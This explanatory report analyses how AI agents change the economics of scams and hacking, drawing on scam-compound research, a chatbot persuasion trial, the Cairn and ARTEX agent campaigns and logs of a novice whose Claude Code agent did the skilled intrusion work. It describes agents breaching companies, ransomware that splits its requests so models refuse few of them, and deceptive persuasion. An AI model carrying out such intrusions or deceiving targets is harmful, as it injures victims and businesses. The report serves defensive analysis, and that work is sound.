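Like the teenagers, an AI agent can stop trains or open doors only through networked systems, which a company can disconnect. TfL had about three days to notice the intruders and respond. Many instances of an agent working at once might give a company less time, although they would probably also be easier to detect.

Stamina and labour limit AI agents much less than they limit people. Two people working 16 hours a day can make only so many calls, whereas AI instances don't sleep and an operator can start more of them. Language models also produce fluent English, so a criminal who speaks none could try a method used mostly by British and American youths. But an agent would still have to persuade a suspicious stranger in a live conversation, and because copies of an agent tend to fail in the same way, a help desk that has learned to recognise one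 could then recognise the rest.

An agent is unlikely to livestream its crimes, as a boastful teenager might, but it can leave a more complete record because the company that runs the model may keep every instruction and reply. The Aurora hackers left such records on an open server. An operator can avoid the company's records by running a freely downloadable model on his own machines, though such models have tended to be less capable than the best commercial ones.

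Police can arrest an agent's operator, and a company can close his account. Either would stop the instances he controls. The arrests of Jubair and Flowers left two fewer experienced callers to carry out attacks, whereas arresting an agent's operator leaves the model available to the next operator, much as Mirai's code remained in use after its authors had pleaded guilty.

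## How scam compounds turn ordinary labour into mass fraud

Scam compounds are guarded sites where organised criminals make people defraud strangers online. In March 2026, INTERPOL, the international police organisation, said they held hundreds of thousands of people of nearly 80 nationalities, according to Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026). Many of these people answered a job advert and then could not leave. They need no experience of fraud, because the gangs split each scam into steps, give them scripts for the simple ones and keep the difficult ones for senior staff.

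### From job advert to laundered money

The compounds are best known for romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster befriends or courts a stranger for weeks before recommending a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, conducted between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the rest included managers, smugglers and money launderers. Many interviewees were found through charities and survivor networks, so people who joined willingly are probably underrepresented. The paper also identifies more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

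Gangs recruit workers with adverts, and debt helps to stop them leaving. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a network of ChatGPT accounts probably based in Preah Sihanouk, a Cambodian province known for scam compounds. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams*, the network used ChatGPT to write social media adverts offering flights, meals, housing and work permits. It also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and attempts to escape. One insider told Gressel and colleagues that workers were even charged for "breathing seaside air".

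New workers start with what researchers call the hook, sending "wrong number" texts or opening conversations from fake dating and social media profiles, often set up with bought identities that cost $70 to $100. They soon ask about the target's job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. In the next stage, called the line, the worker writes to the target every day for weeks or months and gradually mentions a talent for investing. Much of this is copying and pasting, although one Malaysian survivor described extensive training in how to give targets "emotional value".

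Once the target trusts the worker, a senior specialist takes over for the sinker. The specialist signs the target up to a fake trading platform, shows them rising profits and often lets them make a small withdrawal. The gang then demands larger deposits, and invents fees when the victim asks for the money back. A gang can buy a fake platform for a little over $200. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% worked on the hook and the line. The other 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technology.

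A case in the Indian city of Kochi shows how scammers collect the money. Police there arrested a 22-year-old man who had allegedly posed as a woman on a matrimonial website while working in Cambodia for Chinese managers. He used AI tools to make his messages more convincing, according to The New Indian Express' *Indian operatives of Cambodia-based matrimonial scam targeting Kochi doctor held*. His target, a doctor, lost 3.7 million rupees (roughly $40,000). Police also arrested two other men who allegedly withdrew the money through their own bank accounts.

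### One worker's month

ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed online as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella, with instructions to make each target fall in love within four days. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. He told the AP that his captors beat him for being bad at the job, and he paid more than $5,000 to leave, according to WTOP News' *Two victims on opposite sides of the global scam industry* (2026).

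If he kept 100 conversations going at a time and each lasted four days, he could complete about 750 in a month, or 1.5% of the people he targeted. The other 98.5% presumably never replied or soon dropped out. A worker's time therefore limits how many people he can talk to at length much more than how many he can send a first message.

Software already did part of Koorimannil's work. Developers had used American models, mainly ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to build programs that let scammers write in dozens of languages and let managers monitor the scammers. In the 34 interviews that Gressel and colleagues held from late 2024 onwards, every interviewee reported using ChatGPT daily, mostly to polish messages, translate them, and draft replies from the chat history.

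### How much people lose

The most widely quoted estimate of fraud losses, $442 billion, comes from *Global State of Scams* (2025), published by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit based in The Hague. Bloomberg repeated the figure in October 2026. PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026), which covers Bloomberg's report, has the wrong figure in its headline but the right one in its text.

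A research agency surveyed 46,000 adults online in 42 markets for GASA. In the United States, 558 of 2,500 respondents said they had lost money to scams in the previous 12 months. GASA scaled this up to 59.6 million adults and multiplied by the average loss of $1,087 to get $64.8 billion. The American interviews took place in February and March 2025, so most of the losses occurred in 2024, although INTERPOL's assessment dates them to 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* (2026).

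GASA's definition of a scam is broad enough to include a parcel that never arrived and a stranger's use of someone's credit card. GASA also excluded at least the top 2% of reported losses as outliers, which guards against invented answers but can remove genuine victims of the largest frauds. This method would probably leave out an American who told the AP that he had lost $400,000 to a romance-baiting scam.

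The total also depends heavily on method. The previous year's estimate, in GASA's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai Unveil 2024 Global State of Scams Report* (2024), was $1.03 trillion, but it covered the whole world, whereas the $442 billion covers only the 42 markets. For 2026, GASA asked respondents to confirm large losses and discarded contradictory answers, according to its *Measuring What Matters*. The share of adults who said they had lost money then fell from 23% to 9%, according to GASA's *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026). The new questions probably explain more of that fall than any drop in crime does.

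Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults chosen at random, a sounder method than an online panel. Six percent said a scammer had taken money from them in 2025. The results imply 15.1 million victims and losses of about $68 billion. The loss figure is close to GASA's American total, but GASA counted four times as many victims, each losing about a quarter as much. Because the surveys disagree so widely on the number of victims and the average loss, their similar totals don't confirm each other.

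Official reports give much lower totals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, recorded $16 billion in reported losses for 2025. Gallup found that only 13% of victims had told the FTC or federal law enforcement, and complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center also leave out unreported losses. ABC News reported that the FTC estimates total losses for 2024, including unreported ones, at nearly $200 billion. Annual figures for the United States therefore range from $16 billion to nearly $200 billion, depending mainly on how many victims are assumed not to report.

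Gressel and colleagues cite research finding that scammers laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years, or about $19 billion a year. The total excludes money that victims sent by bank transfer or card, and some of it may come from fraudsters outside the compounds.

### A chatbot against university recruits

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could do the line stage. After a pilot with four volunteers, 32 others started the main trial and 22 finished. Each participant texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed both were human. One partner was a person recruited from a university and given six hours of training. The other was an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. Both models were well behind the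 best available by 2026. Both partners followed a plan drawn from real scam playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic.

The researchers built a harness to make the agent seem human. It broke long replies into short messages, added typing errors and delays, summarised each day's conversation and restarted the chat after a long silence. The agent still made mistakes, including forgetting a participant's name, but people accepted its apology for being forgetful.

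On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also gave the agent higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Once told that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it, but by then they were looking for signs of it.

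No scammers took part in the trial, although Prada (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, presented the result as a defeat for them. The human partners had less practice than compound workers and no reason to fear failure. The humans recommended a puzzle game and the agent a productivity tool, so some of the gap may reflect which app people preferred. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than transferring savings. Because participants had to chat every day, the trial did not test the hook, the stage when most targets stop replying. It does show that an agent less capable than today's best can hold a person's trust for a week, longer than the four days Koorimannil had.

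Insiders told the researchers that gangs had run small experiments with automated greetings and with AI replies to several targets at once, but nobody reported a fully automated line stage. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Raids may push gangs towards automation, because AI agents don't need housing. But gangs can also adapt by moving. The AP found at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar after a crackdown in autumn 2025, and other gangs have split into small groups in hotels and rented homes, according to CNA's *Scam losses across Asia estimated at US$136.5b in past year*.

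Others say automation is much further along. GASA's managing director, Jorij Abraham, told CNA in November 2026 that criminals were automating entire scams, though he gave no example. INTERPOL has said that investigators believe AI-enabled fraud is about 4.5 times as profitable as fraud without it, but the difference may arise because richer and better organised gangs adopt AI first.

Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling the sinker for longer. Insiders told them that gangs trust only their most skilled staff with it, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. A gang could keep those specialists, who make up 13% of its staff, and replace the other 87% with AI.

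### What would limit a gang that used agents

The following hypothetical example takes the worker's first two figures from Koorimannil's workload. It assumes that one conversation in a thousand leads to a payment and that the average victim loses $10,000, about twice the mean loss Gallup found for scams of all kinds. The operator's agents hold a hundred times as many conversations but persuade half as well.

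| | Trafficked worker | Operator with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at once | 100 | 10,000 |
| Conversations completed per month | 750 | 75,000 |
| Share who pay | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Loss per victim | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Taken per month | $7,500 | $375,000 |
| Taken per year | $90,000 | $4.5 million |

The worker's figure is at least plausible. If compounds hold 300,000 people and 87% of them chat, it implies a total of about $23 billion a year, not far above the roughly $19 billion that scammers launder in cryptocurrency. The operator takes 50 times as much as the worker, even though the operator's scammers are worse.

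The operator would run short of fake profiles first. Koorimannil's 100 conversations used dozens of profiles, so 10,000 conversations might need about 3,000, which would cost $210,000 to $300,000 at $70 to $100 each. If platforms closed every profile once a month, replacing them would cost more than half of the operator's takings, and at twice a month he would lose money. Even then, the trafficked worker's 30 profiles would bring in more than they cost, because he persuades people twice as often. Agents that persuade poorly are therefore more exposed to account closures than people are. The operator could put more conversations through each profile, but a profile that writes to hundreds of strangers is easier to spot.

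Platforms would have to find those profiles by how they behave, because the messages look innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran three common moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations covering the hook and line stages. None of the tools correctly detected a scam, and the few conversations they flagged contained only harmless remarks that the tools had misread. Closing accounts works better, but nobody outside the companies knows what share of scam accounts they catch. The Hindi news site Live Hindustan reports that OpenAI says it closes about 100,000 scam accounts a month. The Thaiger's *Asia scam losses hit US$136.5 billion as gangs turn to AI* (2026) reports that Meta told a summit in Bangkok it had removed more than 150,000 with the Thai police.

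Payment accounts cost the operator much less. Thai police accuse one group of paying up to 10,000 baht (about $300) for the use of a bank account. Even if banks closed each account after a single payment, the operator would spend about $11,000 a month on accounts for his 37 or 38 victims, or 3% of what he takes. But every account needs a real person willing to lend a name to it, and the money still has to be laundered, which the operator can't do by holding more conversations with victims.

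The number of potential victims is the limit scammers are furthest from reaching. In GASA's 2026 survey, 64% of adults had encountered a scam, 55% of those had interacted with it and 26% of those had lost money, so 9% of all adults lost money. If scammers reached every adult and the newly reached behaved like the rest, the share losing money would rise only to 14%. Sending more first messages would add fairly little. Agents could do more damage by giving weeks of attention to people a human worker would drop as unpromising, and by returning to those who have already paid. About half of the people who lost money said it had happened more than once.

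### Is mass fraud a catastrophe?

Judged by amount alone, scam compounds cause catastrophic harm. Laundered cryptocurrency alone comes to many times the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws each year. But this harm accumulates across hundreds of rival gangs, whose work could not plausibly be called "a single incident". One compound would not qualify today either. In the example, the 261 people who chat in a division of 300 take about $23 million a year, roughly a fortieth of the threshold.

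Agents could change that second point. If each of those 261 people ran agents as the operator does, the division would take almost $1.2 billion a year, and one gang would do as much damage as more than 10,000 workers do now. It would need about 780,000 profiles, so platforms would have a good chance of stopping it. If they failed, the gang would pass $1 billion even though its agents were worse at fraud than the workers they replaced.

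## What an attack attempt costs and when it pays

A gang that used agents would have to pay for profiles and bank accounts as well as for the agents, so it would make money only if enough conversations ended in a payment. The same is true of any attack made for money. On average, an attempt pays when

chance of success × value of a success > cost of the attempt

Dividing both sides by the value gives the break-even success rate, the rate above which an attempt earns more than it costs:

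break-even success rate = cost of the attempt ÷ value of a success

If an attempt costs $10 and a success brings in $1,000, the attacker profits as long as more than one attempt in 100 succeeds. If the cost falls to 10 cents, more than one in 10,000 is enough. The lower cost also makes it profitable to attack poorer victims. At a success rate of one in 100, each success has to bring in more than $1,000 when attempts cost $10, but only more than $10 when they cost 10 cents.

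A clumsy attacker with very low costs can therefore earn more than an expert with high ones. Value here means what the attacker earns, which may be far less than the victim loses. For example, PowerSchool's costs were almost 90 times what its hacker forfeited. Attackers who want attention or destruction don't need to break even.

### Why attackers ignored most people

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a 2011 paper by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, uses this reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though many have poor security. For example, some people use their dog's name as a password, and anyone who learned the name could open the account. But an attacker can't tell in advance who these people are, so he would have to find out a great many dogs' names to profit from the few that work.

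Suppose that finding one name costs $2 in labour, and that one name in 1,000 opens an account worth $500. The attacker would spend $2,000 to earn $500, so he leaves all 1,000 people alone, including the one he could have robbed. If an agent could find each name for 5 cents, he would spend $50 to earn the same $500, making the attack profitable even though nobody's password had become weaker.

Sending spam costs so little that it can be profitable even with an extremely low success rate. Chris Kanich and colleagues measured the success rate of spam in *Spamalytics*, published in 2008. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to lead to a copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy recorded each attempted purchase but took no money. Almost 350 million messages over 26 days produced 28 attempted purchases worth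 $2,732, or about one purchase for every 12 million messages.

The researchers cited a price of a little under $80 to send a million messages. At that price the campaign would have cost about ten times what it brought in, and would have needed roughly one sale per 1.2 million messages to break even. They suggested that Storm's operators might be running the pharmacy campaigns themselves, and so sending messages for much less than the market price.

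Scams that need a conversation also take up the scammer's time, a problem Herley examined in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). The first email costs almost nothing to send, but a scammer must then spend hours on each person who replies, and most of them will never pay. An absurd story about West African riches puts off sceptical readers at the start, so the few who answer are more likely to send money. The compound workers who dropped poor or doubtful targets were saving time in the same way. If agents made each conversation nearly free, scammers would have less need to filter people and could use plausible stories that draw many more replies.

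### Attacks on small groups

Hackers face a similar choice when they look for flaws in software. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the earnings of an exploit, a working method of attacking through a flaw, with a simple formula:

value = profit per exploit × number of people affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

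The cost of attacking a program depends little on how many people use it, because the attacker has to understand the program regardless. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers therefore concentrate on popular software, although its makers protect it best. They also treat all victims alike. Ransomware encrypts everyone's files because nearly everyone wants them back. Finding the one document a particular person would pay most to keep private has taken too much human labour.

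Carlini and colleagues argue that large language models (LLMs) reduce both costs, making it profitable to attack small groups or tailor an attack to one person. Their argument concerns models that were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. *Offense at Scale*, an article by the AI security company Irregular, similarly predicts that a lower cost per target would lead attackers to target smaller organisations they used to ignore.

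To test the first half of the argument, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. They wrote to the developers, but only one replied and fixed the flaw. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 for each severe flaw.

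That price leaves out the work of checking the model's reports, which the model couldn't do itself. If each report took half an hour to check and the checker's time was worth $50 an hour, the labour would cost $1,350, five times as much as the model, bringing the total cost of each severe flaw to $540. To break even on an extension with 1,000 users, an attacker would need 54 cents from each user, compared with 9 cents if the model did all the work. Carlini and colleagues judged the attack still too expensive in 2025. The cost of human checking would disappear if an agent could test its own findings.

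For the second half, the researchers used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50. Language models found about twice as many for $60 to $100, which the researchers estimate is worthwhile if a password is worth more than 40 cents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked out from one man's emails that he was having an affair, which no scanner could have done. Running that model on all the emails would cost several thousand dollars, so a blackmailer who found only this secret would need to get that much for it to break even.

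Prices have since fallen. According to the paper, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. At a hundredth of the cost, the same search would need to earn only tens of dollars to break even.

Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail he loses only 10% of the value. That holds when a failed attempt does him little further harm and nobody notices it, but some mistakes do more damage. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign, investigated by the security firm Gambit, in which an agent's own clean-up routine destroyed a victim's data. A criminal who had planned to sell that data back would have had nothing to sell.

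### A ransomware run for less than a dollar

The laboratory ransomware mentioned earlier shows how little one stage of an attack can cost. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains instructions in plain English instead of finished attack code. Once running on a victim's computer, the program prompts a language model to write the code it needs. It surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, encrypts, copies or destroys them, and writes a ransom note that refers to what it found. No human takes part after the start. The researchers used freely downloadable models, and each request looked harmless on its own, although the models refused a few.

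According to New York University, where the team works, a complete run used about 23,000 tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge by), which would cost roughly $0.70 at commercial prices. If an attacker had no other costs and earned $100 from each payment, one payment in about 140 runs would be enough to break even.

But other steps do cost money. The researchers assumed the program was already on the victim's machine and left out the ransom negotiation and payment. They also excluded gaining administrator rights, evading security software and spreading to other computers, which is most of what an affiliate does for his share of a ransom. The $0.70 therefore covers only the part that gangs can already rent as finished software. The model mainly saves money on tailoring the attack, since it can choose files and write threats for each victim. Raz and colleagues expect criminals to use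 such models on lower-value targets that weren't worth a human operator's time.

### The Cairn campaign, 2026

A campaign in autumn 2026 provides figures for breaking in, the stage Raz and colleagues left out. The attackers used Cairn, a free program that coordinates several AI agents. A user gives it a starting point and a goal, and the agents post their findings to a shared board. Some users left their control panels open to the internet. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, found more than 20 that appeared to belong to criminals and described them in *Inside Cairn* (2026).

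The most active group wrote its instructions in Chinese and ran 14 of the panels. It also seems to have automated its supply of targets. One typical task described a list of online shops in four countries, each with 200,000 to 1.5 million visits, where software had already confirmed that a customer could place an order. Fagerland thinks the group wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from them later.

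*How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes one hacker behind this activity. The hacker began on September 25 and gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. By mid-October, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into the sites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. They appeared to be using a mixture of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

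With figures rounded to 1,200 sites and 100 breaches, one attempt in 12 (8%) succeeded, and an attempt cost about $4 and a breach about $50. Successful break-ins took around 23 hours. If a person had spent 23 hours on each site at an assumed $50 an hour, each attempt would have cost $1,150 and, at the same success rate, each breach $13,800. The table shows the success rate the agent and the person would each need to break even, depending on what a breach is worth to the attacker.

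| Value of one breach | Break-even rate with agents ($4 an attempt) | Break-even rate for a person ($1,150 an attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4% | Cannot break even |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | Cannot break even |
| $10,000 | 0.04% | 11.5% |
| $100,000 | 0.004% | 1.2% |

If one attempt in 12 succeeds, a human attacker would lose money on any site worth less than $13,800 to him, while agents would profit from any site worth more than $50. Shops between those two figures had some protection because attacking them wasn't worth a week of anyone's work, and agents at this price would remove that protection.

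The agents could also have been much worse at hacking and still have covered their cost. If a breach were worth $10,000, one success in 2,500 attempts would be enough. But an attacker with that success rate would soon run out of targets. He would have about a 38% chance of breaching at least one site in 1,200 attempts, and retrying the same sites with the same model might only repeat the same failures.

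### Uncertainty about the costs

The $50 cost per successful attack is less certain than the headlines suggest. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), NorForge calculated it by dividing an estimated average cost of $5 per attempt, including failures, by an estimated success rate of about 10%. It had no record of the tokens the agents used. The groups also defined a completed task differently.

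The counts of attempts also differ. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* (2026), an article on the website Lowyat.NET, attributes 1,139 of the 1,269 projects that NorForge tracked to the Chinese-language group, while Reuters reports that the hacker it describes tried more than 1,200 sites. This difference barely changes the cost per breach, but an error in the token estimate would change it directly. If the agents used five times as many tokens as NorForge assumed, a breach would cost $250, still far below the assumed cost of a person's time.

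The human figure is at least as uncertain, because the 23 hours covers only successful attempts. A sensible person would give up on a hopeless site early. If they spent two hours on each of the 11 failures and 23 hours on the one success, a breach would cost $2,250, not $13,800. The agents would still be 45 times cheaper, down from 276 times in the first calculation. Someone very experienced might also need less than 23 hours.

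Tokens are also only part of the cost, as *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, points out. The hacker needed servers, a list of targets and some time to set up and watch 14 panels. If he worked full time for three weeks at the same $50 an hour, his labour would add $6,000 and bring the cost per breach to about $110. Attacking ten times as many sites would take hardly any more labour, so the cost per breach would fall back towards $50 in larger campaigns.

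A criminal could also spend more on each site. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated company and industrial networks. Raising an agent's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%. If the full 59% gain applied to the shops, spending ten times as much per site would raise the success rate from about 8% to 13%, and each additional breach would cost around $760. A criminal targeting small shops would do better to spend the money on more sites, while one targeting a rich company would do better to let the agents keep trying. The $50 figure therefore applies to sites that agents could breach with modest effort.

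### How much a breach is worth

Nobody outside the group knows what the campaign earned. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the agents had entered a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a supplier-run site. Companies have reasons to play down a breach, but a well-known name on the victim list doesn't mean the hacker reached anything valuable. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) reports that The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions.

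Even if most of these sites are worth nothing to a criminal, the average value can still exceed $50, because a few may be worth a great deal. In the campaign against online shops, Sela counted at least 27 companies compromised between September 10 and 15. Over the whole campaign, Sela counted at least 600,000 unexpired card records stolen, all from two companies. When attempts are cheap, an attacker can try many shops without knowing beforehand which ones hold card records.

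The Cairn group may also have made its own break-ins less valuable. Its open panels showed the victims' weaknesses and passwords to anyone who found them, including rival criminals, and NorForge has begun warning the companies. A hacker who plans to return later to make money has wasted the work of breaking in if the owner closes the way in first.

The value of an attack also falls as attacks become common. Stolen cards presumably become cheaper when more thieves sell them, and victims learn to keep backups or refuse to pay. About 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, and the median payment was nearly $60,000. Using that median as a rough average, each attack brought in about $17,000. If only one victim in ten paid, each attack would bring in about $6,000. A gang that spent $13,800 of labour on each break-in would then have to stop, but one that spent $50 could continue. Refusing to pay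 therefore deters gangs that rely on human labour sooner than those that use agents, unless defenders can also make each attempt more expensive or less likely to work.

The same arithmetic applies to cumulative harm. If each breach costs a shop $10,000 to repair, whatever the attacker earns, $1 billion in damage would take 100,000 breaches and, at the Cairn success rate, 1.2 million attempts. Agents would need about $5 million worth of tokens. People spending 23 hours on each attempt would need 27.6 million hours, the work of about 14,000 people for a year, and their labour would cost $1.4 billion, more than the damage. An operator with agents could afford the attempts, but would have to find 1.2 million sites as weak as the 1,200 that the Cairn agents tried, and reach them before the makers of the shops' software fixed the flaws.

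## What novices have done with AI agents, and whose skill it took

The Cairn campaign showed that agents can break into small sites cheaply, but it did not show whether a beginner could have run it. In 2026 investigators described several other attackers who relied heavily on AI, some of whom seemed to know little about hacking. A capability ceiling would have made a difference only in cases where the agent supplied the expert skill.

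### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

A firewall controls which traffic may enter an organisation's network. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker took over more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the campaign. Amazon's security researchers think the attacker was one person or a small group, motivated by money, with low-to-medium technical ability.

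The attacker logged in with commonly reused passwords and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. This worked because the owners had left the login pages open to the internet and didn't require a second proof of identity. The campaign compromised an average of about 15 firewalls a day. Some organisations owned several of the devices, so there were fewer than 600 victims.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write the programs and plan the attacks. AWS observed that so much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers. The programs did what the attacker needed but failed in unusual situations. In several organisations the attacker copied the complete database of staff passwords and then targeted the backup servers, which may have been preparation for ransomware, though AWS reported none.

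When the simplest methods failed, the attacker largely failed too. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attack had failed. In their notes, the attacker described one victim's key systems as "well-protected". After such failures the attacker moved on to easier targets.

Getting into the firewalls therefore required no expert skill from the human or the AI. An agent well below expert level could have tried the same passwords and written equally clumsy programs. Getting from a firewall to a database of passwords takes more knowledge, but it is routine work for professional network testers, and free tools automate much of it.

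Amazon sells security tools and recommends several of them in the same post, so its conclusion that basic precautions stop such attackers serves its own interest. But the evidence for the attacker's failures is good, because the attacker left plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server.

### A beginner whose agent did the skilled work

A different attacker broke into at least 14 companies with Anthropic's Claude Code and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's Codex. He had copied the agents onto a server he had hacked. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's files and gave them to OALABS, a security research group. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) summarises what OALABS found in the logs of more than 1,000 sessions.

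The attacker often typed a vague instruction such as "recon this". The agent looked for exposed systems, identified likely weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it worked and collected the data. It also drafted a report on each victim, with an estimate of the stolen data's value. The attacker once asked it to edit his CV, which contained his full name and education. OALABS believes he is a young man in Addis Ababa. The logs contain no sign that he made money from the break-ins.

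These logs are unusually direct evidence because they record both what the human asked for and what the agent did. They show that the agent supplied most of the technical skill. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex, at least one generation behind the best available. A model can be behind the best and still be at expert level. Aguirre's scheme counts OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, so it would almost certainly count Opus 4.5 too.

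A limit on the AI's capabilities would probably have hindered this attacker a great deal, since he seems to have had little skill of his own. OALABS opposes stricter refusals by AI models because they also obstruct legitimate security work, but that view has little bearing on who did the technical work recorded in the logs.

### RAND's two studies

Nobody knows what the man behind the 14 break-ins could have done without an agent, so they don't show how much skill an agent can add. RAND, an American non-profit research institute, has tested this more carefully using capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer to find a hidden piece of text.

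In RAND's first study, people attempted the challenges with the help of AI chatbots, and the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to a coding agent. (This is Jair Aguirre, not the Anthony Aguirre who proposed the three-property scheme.)

| | Study with people, 2025 | Retest with an agent, 2026 |
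|---|---|---|
| Who did the hacking | Novices and technical users, some with a security background, advised by chatbots | Claude Code, given simple prompts that required no security knowledge |
| Models | The best chatbots of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour for each challenge |
| Result | No statistically significant benefit; almost nobody solved the harder challenges | The agent solved every challenge, for under $20 in all |

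Between the studies, the models improved and an agent replaced the chatbot. A person using a chatbot has to understand its advice, type the commands and describe what went wrong, while an agent does all of that itself. The retest used only strong models, so it can't show how much each change mattered. Giving a weaker model the same harness would show whether an agent below expert level could also do what the human participants couldn't.

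The retest also included no novices. RAND's researchers gave the prompts and stepped in when a process got stuck, and they infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same. That seems reasonable, but some beginners might give up before the agent finished or not notice that it was stuck. At least one model also built on progress another model had left on the target, which saved time and money, so the figures may slightly overstate the agents' performance.

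Nobody was watching the targets for intruders or shutting them out, so Sperisen and colleagues expect future tests to need active defenders. Their results support the idea that agents can give a novice expert skill. Technical users had failed at the harder challenges with eight hours and a chatbot, so an agent that solved them in an hour was more skilled than a technical user, at least for this kind of problem.

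### ARTEX and the skill built into a harness

Expert skill can also be built into the harness. In July 2026, the developer Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program for testing an organisation's own security. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides it into smaller tasks for several AI agents. It has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek's. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

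Criminals were using ARTEX within about a month. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on November 13, warned that the program lets attackers with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. In some cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The developer withdrew the program on October 8, but copies and a paid version remain available.

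Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that Check Point Research found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel, of which 1,608 were open to the public in November. Some of these systems were probably run by security teams testing their own networks, so the count shows how widely the program has spread but not how many people have misused it.

The best-documented criminal user is a 32-year-old South Korean, the alleged leader of a group of seven. Police say the group broke into about 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026, including hospitals, universities and golf courses, and stole 8.2 million records. He had worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, carrying out simulated attacks, according to a Taiwanese news report, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026). News reports often call him self-taught, though. He studied arts and sport, and told police that he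 had learned from YouTube and blogs.

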